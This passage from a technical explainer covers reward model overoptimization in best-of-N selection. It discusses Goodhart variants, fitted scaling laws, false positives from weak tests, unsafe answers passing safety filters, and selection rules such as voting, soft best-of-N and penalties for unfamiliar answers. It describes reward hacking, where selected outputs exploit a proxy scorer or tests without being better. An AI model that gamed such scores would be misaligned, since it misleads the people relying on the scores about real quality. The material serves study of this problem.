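Real errors are rarely independent of quality. Suppose a model writes three types of answers. Mediocre answers make up 70% of its output and have a proxy score and a true quality of 0. Good answers make up 29.9% and score 1 on both. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, which have a true quality of 0 but a proxy score of 2 because the reward model overrates some feature they have.

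Best-of-N returns a good answer if the pool contains no exploit and isn't entirely mediocre. The expected true quality is therefore

$$0.999^N - 0.7^N.$$

| N | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

True quality peaks when N is 16 or 17. Beyond about 1,200 candidates, the user would do better with a single random answer, although the proxy score is still rising.

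An ordinary test of the reward model would hardly reveal the problem, because the proxy score and the true quality have a correlation of 0.99 over the model's answers. Only one in 500 random pairs of answers contains an exploit, but best-of-1,000 selects for exploits.

### Errors with heavy tails

Large errors can also cancel the benefit of selection when they are unrelated to quality, if they are common enough. Whether they are depends on the upper tail of the error distribution. The probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed distribution, and at least exponentially in a light-tailed one, such as the normal distribution.

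Suppose an answer's proxy score is the sum of its quality and an error, both standard normal. If the score is 10, the most likely split is a quality of 5 and an error of 5. If the error is instead heavy-tailed, with a probability density that falls as the cube of its size, the most likely split is a quality of 0.3 and an error of 9.7. For a score of 100, the most likely quality drops to 0.03, so higher scores are less informative about quality.

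*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a rule that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold. It proves that as the threshold rises, the average true quality of the accepted answers returns to that of an unselected answer if the score's error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is thinner than exponential and true quality has no upper limit, the average quality grows without limit instead. Selecting the best answer from a very large pool has a similar effect to raising the threshold, since the winner almost certainly exceeds any given threshold.

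To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal. The evidence was less clear for its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, but such sequences are much less like the texts a user would select among. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the ones they found scored only moderately higher than ordinary text and were so improbable that a model would practically never write them.

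These results make it less likely that selection loses all its benefit, at least for those two reward models. They don't rule out the exploits in the previous example, which can occur without heavy tails or independent errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors probably aren't independent in practice.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, and Gao and colleagues applied them to reward models.

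Regressional Goodhart is caused by noise in the score. The highest-scoring candidate's true quality is lower than its score suggests, but it still rises with the score if the noise is well behaved.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may have learned to score longer answers higher without limit. This rule works until selection finds answers longer than any in the data.

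Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may give higher scores for length itself. Selection then favors answers that are long for other reasons and contain no more information.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that deliberately manipulates its score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their measurements might not apply to models that can.

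### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure overoptimization over thousands of candidates per prompt, which would have taken far too many human judgments. They replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project whose scores they treated as the true reward. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and used each proxy to select among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

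The gold score first rose and then fell as N grew. They described it with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score over a single draw and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy.

The square root appears because the highest of N normally distributed scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so under pure noise the gain is approximately proportional to $d$. The first term, $\alpha d$, has this form, and Gao and colleagues interpret its slower growth relative to the proxy score as regressional Goodhart. They attribute the second term, $-\beta d^2$, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Noise that met their assumptions could not have made the gold score fall.

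The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows with the logarithm of N, the decline can be slow. If the peak is at 148 candidates, the formula gives 90% of the greatest gain at N = 16, 95% at N = 1,000, 66% at N = 60,000 and zero at about N = 24 million. In the three-type example, the gain falls much faster, because best-of-N always returns an exploit once the pool contains one.

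A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves, so the best evidence for this one is that it predicted later results. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. When they then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000, it accurately predicted the gold scores.

They also varied the proxy, its training data and the model that wrote the answers:

- Larger proxies led to better gold scores. Both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, and $\beta$ decreased, which means less overoptimization.
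- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Beyond that point, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Repeating the same comparisons four times had no effect on the gold score, but four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially.
- A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

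The last result matters to anyone who replaces the generator but keeps the reward model, because better candidates didn't make selection with a weak reward model any safer in this experiment.

### Overoptimization under reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues trained the same model against the same kind of proxy with reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and fell again, but a different formula fitted better:

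$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The formula can't hold for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved the answers less than best-of-N and also overoptimized less. Part of reinforcement learning's divergence has no effect on the reward, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is safer.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning look more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score. In their summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that people rated summaries from the two methods about equally at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model.

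Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Checks with human judges

A gold reward model is a convenient way to evaluate outputs, but its scores are questionable because it resembles the proxies. If both overrate the same feature, selecting for that feature will look like an improvement in the experiment. Actual losses can therefore be larger than the measured ones.

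Stiennon and colleagues used people as judges in the comparison described in the first section, which went up to 2,048 summaries per post. Their data on how often each score matched human choices help explain why quality peaked sooner and lower under ROUGE, the measure of word overlap, than under their reward models. On summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, ROUGE matched the labelers' choices about 57% of the time. On the better summaries from models trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models matched them 62% of the time.

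This is a direct measurement of extremal Goodhart. A scorer's accuracy on average answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that strong selection returns. Even a learned reward model can fail completely on those answers. When Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize a summarization policy far enough against an early version of their reward model, the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

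### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the highest attainable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) proposes one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence, the gain over the reference policy grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

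A simplified model leads to this result. It treats every possible answer as a separate item whose true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A comparison provides information only about the two answers in it, so $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. Even a perfect reading of the data can do no better than choose the best of those $2M$, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows as $\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$. A separate argument limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever the data. If only a fraction $p$ of the answers suit a given prompt, the two limits together are

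$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit grows very slowly with the amount of data. With $p = 1$ and no cap on divergence, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Under the formula, a larger divergence is also useful only with enough comparisons, so the right N for a reward model trained on little data may be far too small for one trained on more.

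The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$.

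A curve based on plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this evidence hardly distinguishes it from the proposed law. In the paper's tests, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the two larger proxies' results better when the labels were free of noise. When random errors changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better. It is safer to conclude that returns diminish roughly logarithmically than to rely on the square root.

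The simplified model also leaves out generalization. A real reward model can score an answer that wasn't in its training data by its resemblance to answers that were, which is the reason for training one. The formula gives a limit on what the best use of the data can achieve, but it doesn't predict how far the true reward falls if a user draws too many candidates.

### When there is only one turning point

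If the true reward always rose to one peak and then fell as N grew, a developer could increase it until the results got worse and then stop. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied when the true reward follows this pattern.

Let $u$ be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $r(u)$ be the average true reward at that rank. Taking N draws gives the winner's rank a density of $Nu^{N-1}$, so the average true reward is

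$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Treating N as continuous and integrating by parts gives its rate of change:

$$f'(N) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^N(-\log u)\,du.$$

The slope $r'(u)$ is positive if answers just above rank $u$ are better than those just below it, and negative if they are worse. As N grows, the factor $u^N$ shifts the weight toward higher ranks. If the true reward rises up to some rank and then falls, the positive slopes dominate at first and the negative ones may dominate later. Once they do, increasing N only gives them more weight, so $f$ can change direction at most once.

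Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns for the true reward: rising throughout, rising then falling, falling then rising, and falling throughout. If there is at most one turn, the slopes of $r$ at the lowest and highest ranks determine the pattern. In the three-type example, the true reward is 0, 1 and 0 in order of proxy score, so it has a single peak.

Their theorem claims at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and for ranks above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. The reward model overrates most of the top tenth, but the very best answers by its score really are good. The average true reward is then

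$$0.9^N - 0.5^N + 1 - 0.999^N.$$

It rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. A developer who stopped increasing N at the first fall would miss the slightly better result at N = 1,000, though that result takes far more samples. A developer who tested only N = 45 would conclude the scorer is useless.

It takes experiments to find out how often real reward models behave like this. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and had them choose among as many as 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some of the training sets had a quarter of their labels wrong. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all.

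### The ceiling from false positives

Tests and other pass-or-fail verifiers avoid some of these problems because all passing answers get the same score. But they have their own limit when they accept wrong answers (false positives).

Suppose that a model solves a problem correctly in 10% of attempts. A test passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are correct and pass, and 45 of the 900 wrong ones pass too. If the system returns any program that passes, the answer is correct with probability

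$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90\times 0.05} = 0.69.$$

More attempts make it more likely that at least one program passes, and with 50 attempts this is practically certain. But extra attempts don't change the proportion of correct programs among those that pass, so accuracy can't exceed 69%.

The ceiling depends on the generator as well as the test. With the same test, the ceiling is 95% for a model that is right half the time and only 17% for one that is right 1% of the time. If the test passes 0.5% of wrong programs instead of 5%, the original model's ceiling rises from 69% to 96%. With a proof checker, the ceiling is close to 100%.

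Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked whether those programs were correct using an extended version of each set with many more tests. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

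The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Several weak models therefore had accuracy ceilings below what GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, achieved in one attempt, however many samples they drew. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor original tests, and better tests for those tasks would have raised the ceilings considerably.

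A wrong program can also do more harm than a correct one does good. If it passes the tests, it may reach users, whereas if no program passes, the task just goes back to a person. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each false positive a penalty of up to 8, and no result a value of 0. Even when computation was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for weak models it could be zero.

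An example shows why the best number of attempts is finite. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model is right 50% of the time on the easy ones and 1% of the time on the hard ones. The test again passes all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. A correct program is worth 1 and a false positive is worth −1. The average value per task peaks at 0.36 with four attempts and falls to 0.12 with a very large number. By the fourth attempt, the system has found a program that passes the test for 95% of the easy tasks. Further attempts mostly find passing programs for the hard tasks, and five out of six of those are wrong.

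*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic checks of the final answer with manual checks of the whole solution. Accuracy generally rose with N under both checks, but it was lower under manual checks at every N because some solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The gap was larger on harder benchmarks, and it was larger for general-purpose models than for models specialized in math. Brown and colleagues found that over 90% of correct answers to grade-school problems had sound reasoning, but the share may therefore be lower for competition problems.

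### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Many systems also discard answers that a safety model classifies as harmful, then use a reward model to choose among the rest. The filter misses a few unsafe answers, and if the reward model mistakenly scores one of them highest, best-of-N selects it.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that this can happen however accurate the filter is on average. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. Best-of-N then returns an unsafe answer with probability $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. With a better filter that cuts the 1% to 0.1%, best-of-N reaches the same probabilities when N is about ten times as large.

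In the simulation, selection by the reward model favored unsafe answers even though their true reward was much lower on average. Of all answers, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's scores were five times as noisy for unsafe answers as for safe ones. The share of unsafe results rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the answers that passed kept the share near its starting level, so the reward model's ranking caused the increase.

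The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, filtered them with one safety model and judged the results with another. On the same answers, the share of unsafe results rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256 with the Beaver reward model, but fell to 6.8% with Skywork.

An unsafe answer can win because the pool has no safe answer that passes the filter, or because it outscores the safe ones. At N = 256, the lack of a safe answer accounted for 1.6 percentage points with both reward models. Unsafe answers outscored safe ones in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The choice of reward model therefore made a large difference to safety, even with the same filter. One likely reason is that a reward model trained mainly for helpfulness can score compliance with a harmful request above a refusal.

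The judge in this experiment was a trained classifier, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The improvement with Skywork was shown only for the pool sizes tested, and a few unsafe answers with extreme scores could still dominate selection from a much larger pool. Limiting how strongly the system selects for high scores prevents such answers from dominating, but it can't remove those that have already passed the filter.

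### What overselected answers look like

Excessive length is the most familiar sign. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments, optimized models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred a short one. Formatting can have a similar effect. If the better answers in the training data used headings and bullet points more often, a reward model may give higher scores for the layout itself, and selection will favor neatly organized answers whose content is no better.

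Incorrect code that passes weak tests also tends to have other faults. Stroebl and colleagues asked models for particular naming conventions, comments and limits on line length. The false positives met these requirements less well than the correct programs did, for every model and on every measure.

Confident errors are harder to recognize because the answers read well. Gao and colleagues show the answer that a weak 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

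| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

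Best-of-N picks the right answer at N = 10, but from larger pools it picks fluent definitions of other things, some of which have holes or water in them. The gold reward model also makes a mistake here, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. Its highest score in the table went to the answer picked from 30,000 candidates, although selection that strong had already made answers worse on average over many prompts. To tell whether N is too large, developers therefore need an average over many prompts, from a judge that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

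## Selection rules that trust the score less than the maximum does

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, regardless of how many candidates agree with each other or whether the winner resembles the reward model's training data. Other selection rules use this information, or limit how much a high score counts, to reduce the harm when the top score is wrong.

### Counting votes

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer in the pool and needs no scorer. It works when the model reaches the right answer more often than any single wrong one, even if most of its answers are wrong. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

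In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that best-of-N is random, since a new pool may produce a different winner. With N = 64, they estimated that its success rate was between 10% and 90% on about 175 of 500 multiple-choice math questions. If the right answer is the most likely winner on such a question, running best-of-N on many pools and returning the most frequent winner would find it reliably.

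New pools are expensive, so Majority of the Bests makes them from the old one:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and note the final answer of the highest-scoring pick. The number m is smaller than N.
3. Repeat this many times and return the final answer that won most often.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling bootstrapping. A formula can replace the repetition. Rank the candidates from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest. The candidate at rank $k$ wins a resampled pool if all m picks have rank $k$ or lower and at least one of them is $k$ itself, which has probability

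$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m.$$

A final answer's share of wins is the sum of these probabilities over the candidates that reach it. The table shows an invented pool of eight solutions to a math problem, with m = 2.

| Rank | Final answer | Score | Chance of winning a resampled pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.10 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.20 | 3/64 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.40 | 5/64 |
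| 4 | 12 | 0.45 | 7/64 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.50 | 9/64 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.55 | 11/64 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.90 | 13/64 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.95 | 15/64 |

The four rules return four different answers from this pool.

| Final answer | Votes | Total score | Share of wins | Rule that returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.75 | 17% | Majority vote |
| 15 | 2 | 1.30 | 28% | Weighted best-of-N |
| 18 | 2 | 1.05 | 31% | Majority of the Bests |
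| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 23% | Best-of-N |

The value of m determines how much the scores count. With m = 1, Majority of the Bests is a majority vote. With m = N, the top candidate appears in at least 63% of the resampled pools and wins each of those, so the rule always picks the same answer as best-of-N. In a pool as small as this one, even m = 3 makes 20 the winner. Rakhsha and colleagues set m either to the square root of N or to the value at which the shares of wins change least from one m to the next. In their tests, both methods came close to the best accuracy any m could give.

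Weighted best-of-N has a problem with ordinary reward models because their scores have no natural zero point. Adding 1 to every score in the example changes the method's choice from 15 to 12, because 12 has an extra vote. The same change has no effect on best-of-N or Majority of the Bests, which use only the order of the scores. If most scores are negative, an extra vote for an answer will usually lower its total.

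Rakhsha and colleagues compared the rules with N = 128. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with a reward model of the same size. The standard errors are about one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted best-of-N | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.95 | 66.40 | 67.45 | 69.95 |
| MMLU-Pro, math | 66.10 | 65.60 | 64.35 | 69.30 |
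| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.00 | 52.50 | 53.10 | 56.45 |
| GSM8K | 80.95 | 80.40 | 81.25 | 82.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.70 | 76.20 | 54.90 | 77.40 |

Weighted best-of-N could have collapsed on CommonsenseQA because of negative scores. Majority of the Bests did better than best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three generators and two reward models. Its largest gain on MATH-500 was from 51.55% to 62.90%, but weighted best-of-N also reached 62.90% there.

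Returning the most likely winner can also make results worse, as a simplified model of a true-or-false question shows. Each solution's score is exponentially distributed random noise with a mean of 1, plus 1 if the solution is correct. With unlimited candidates and a generator that is right 30% of the time, best-of-N is right 54% of the time and Majority of the Bests is always right. If the generator is right only 25% of the time, those figures fall to 48% and zero. The rule therefore helps most when the generator and the scorer are good enough to make the right answer the most likely winner, but not good enough to make it nearly certain to win.

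### Removing rare answers before ranking

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses votes only as a filter. The rule groups candidates with equivalent final answers and discards every group whose share of the pool is below a threshold. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest score or, if the user may submit $k$ answers, the top $k$. In the paper's experiments, a group's score was the average of its members' scores. In the eight-candidate example, a threshold of two votes removes the answer 20, and the rule returns 15.

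The filter works because a reward model can't be very wrong about a common answer without having a large average error. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of its scores over the generator's answers. An answer with probability $p$ contributes $p$ times its squared error to that average, so its error can be at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the generator gives an answer 1% of the time, the error on that answer is at most 0.2. If the generator gives an answer once in a million attempts, the bound is 20, which rules nothing out when scores run from 0 to 1.

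On MATH-500, with 500 candidates per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, best-of-N solved 83.6% of the problems and majority vote solved 86.4%. Best-of-Majority solved 87.4%, only five problems more than majority vote, with the best threshold tested, which required an answer to appear in at least 1.5% of the pool, or eight solutions. The differences almost disappeared when each method was allowed ten answers per problem. On AIME competition problems, best-of-N tended to get worse as the pool grew from 100 to 2,000 candidates, while Best-of-Majority remained fairly stable.

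In theory, the threshold should be three quarters of the right answer's probability, but nobody knows that probability in advance. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts, a threshold of 1.5% will almost certainly remove the right answer. Vote-based rules would probably also have discarded the rare correct solution that the process reward model found in Lightman and colleagues' trigonometry example. Di and colleagues prove that even weighted voting with a perfect reward model can fail when several wrong answers are each much more common than the right one.

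Voting also requires a way to decide whether two candidates give the same answer. A short script can check whether 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, and AlphaCode matches programs by their outputs. But two essays are practically never identical. If no candidates match, a majority vote is a random choice, and both weighted best-of-N and Majority of the Bests return the same candidate as plain best-of-N.

### Softer choices for open-ended answers

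Soft best-of-N needs no matching. It picks candidate $i$ from the pool with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

where $r_i$ is the candidate's score and $\tau$ is a temperature. The rule approaches best-of-N as $\tau$ goes to 0, and a random choice as $\tau$ becomes very large. The four summaries of the job-offer post in the first section had proxy scores of 1.2, 0.1, −0.6 and 1.9, and the top score belonged to a padded summary. With $\tau = 1$, soft best-of-N returns the padded summary 57% of the time and the best one 28% of the time. The expected true quality is 0.88, compared with 0.80 for best-of-4.

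As N grows, the rule's distribution approaches the exponentially tilted policy, which is the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the rule's distribution is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right).$$

Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats requires 14 candidates at $\tau = 0.5$, 367 at $\tau = 0.2$ and about 55,000 at $\tau = 0.1$, so the bound is useful only for fairly gentle selection.

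In the previous section's example with three types of answers, 29.9% are good and 0.1% are exploits. With unlimited candidates, soft best-of-N returns a good answer 82% of the time with $\tau = 0.25$ and 85% at the best temperature. Soft best-of-N therefore avoids the collapse at large N, but ordinary best-of-N does better when N is chosen well, returning a good answer 98% of the time at N = 16.

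There is less evidence from real language models. Di and colleagues found that soft best-of-N did worse than Best-of-Majority on MATH-500 for every number of submitted answers they tested. Answers to those problems can be matched, so the comparison doesn't show how soft best-of-N performs on open-ended tasks, where it would be most useful.

Minimum Bayes risk selection, long used in speech recognition and machine translation, returns the candidate that is most similar on average to the rest of the pool. If similarity is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise, this is a majority vote. A graded measure of similarity extends voting to texts that don't match exactly. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) adds average similarity, multiplied by a weight, to the reward. With a weight of 1, a candidate with a reward of 1.6 and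 an average similarity of 0.8 beats one with a reward of 2.0 and an average similarity of 0.3.

This favors typical answers, so it can reject an unusual answer that is better. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of N, from 120 pairs for 16 candidates to about 131,000 for 512. For this reason, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) calls the method impractical even for moderate pools. This objection is strongest when a language model has to read each pair. If the measure is the cosine similarity of embeddings, each candidate needs only one pass through a model, and the comparisons take little compute.

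### Several reward models

An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models. A cautious rule ranks candidates by their lowest score, or by their average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models, so a bad candidate is usually selected only if every model overrates it.

Even a plain average helps if the models make different mistakes. In the previous section's calculation with 100 candidates, true quality and noise both had a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's expected true quality was 1.77. Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent noise of that size raises it to 2.29, close to the maximum of 2.51. If half of the noise variance is common to all five, the result is 1.98, and adding more models can't raise it above 2.05.

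Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, such as a preference for long answers. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." The computation for scoring also grows in proportion to the number of models.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model's internal activity can show that an answer is unlike those the model judges well. Yu and colleagues use this signal in a method they call caution, because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique. Curiosity rewards an agent for reaching situations where a predictor makes large errors, since these situations are likely to be new, whereas caution treats such errors as a warning.

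The method works as follows:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the generator.
2. Run the reward model on them and record its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small second network to predict this hidden state from the prompt and the answer. No labels are necessary.
4. For each new candidate, measure the squared prediction error and subtract it, multiplied by a weight, from the reward model's score.
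5. Return the candidate with the highest result.

The second network predicts well on answers like those in its training set and badly on unusual ones. Yu and colleagues trained it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K training problems, then selected among up to 512 answers to each new problem from three benchmarks. The reward model was OASST, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

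| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty raised the peak by 3.3 points and removed most of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer worked better. The penalty succeeded there, but the result also means that OASST was a poor scorer for those tasks. A user who gets this result should look for another reward model before tuning the penalty.

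Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, and a network trained on typical answers would flag a missing marker as unusual whether or not the mathematics was right. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the marker near the top of 1,000 candidates, and it fell to 996th place when caution was applied. On a different problem, the top candidate under caution was short, correct and in the right format.

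When the second network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden state, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. A larger second network predicted the hidden states much better but made selection slightly worse, probably because it also predicted the hidden states of unusual answers well. Caution needs access to the reward model's hidden states, which a commercial scoring service may not provide. Like voting, it also penalizes unusual answers that are right.

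### What an imperfect score must cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward a selection rule has to lose because its reward model is imperfect. For a single prompt, they compare the rule's average true reward with that of some better policy $\pi^*$, and call the difference regret. Their bounds use $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared error of the proxy reward over the reference policy's answers, and the coverage coefficient

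$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],$$

which measures how much more probability $\pi^*$ gives its answers than the reference policy $\pi$ does. If the reference policy is right one time in 16, and $\pi^*$ gives only those right answers in the same proportions, $C$ is 16.

For rewards between 0 and $R$, and for N larger than roughly $C$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

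$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of $\pi^*$. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was before selection. If the reward model's errors are on exactly those answers, the mean squared error after selection is up to N times as large, and its square root is up to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$.

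The table shows both terms for $C = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, leaving out the constant and the logarithm.

| N | Loss from too few candidates | Loss from errors in the score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 217 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N is 217. At 10,000, the bound allows for the loss of the whole range of rewards.

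Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule there are problems on which its regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however many candidates it uses. This lower bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the upper bound on regret for best-of-N with the ideal N is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. If a developer reduces the reward model's error to an eighth, the lower bound also falls to an eighth, but the upper bound for best-of-N falls only to about a quarter.

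A second lower bound shows that this is a weakness of best-of-N itself, not just of the proof. For every N, there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which the regret of best-of-N is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues attribute this to N controlling both how many answers the rule can search and how far it can move from the reference policy. Increasing N to improve the search necessarily also lets the rule move further from that policy.

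### Separating the search from the strength of selection

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, uses N only for the search and a second number, $\beta$, for the limit. It tries to sample from

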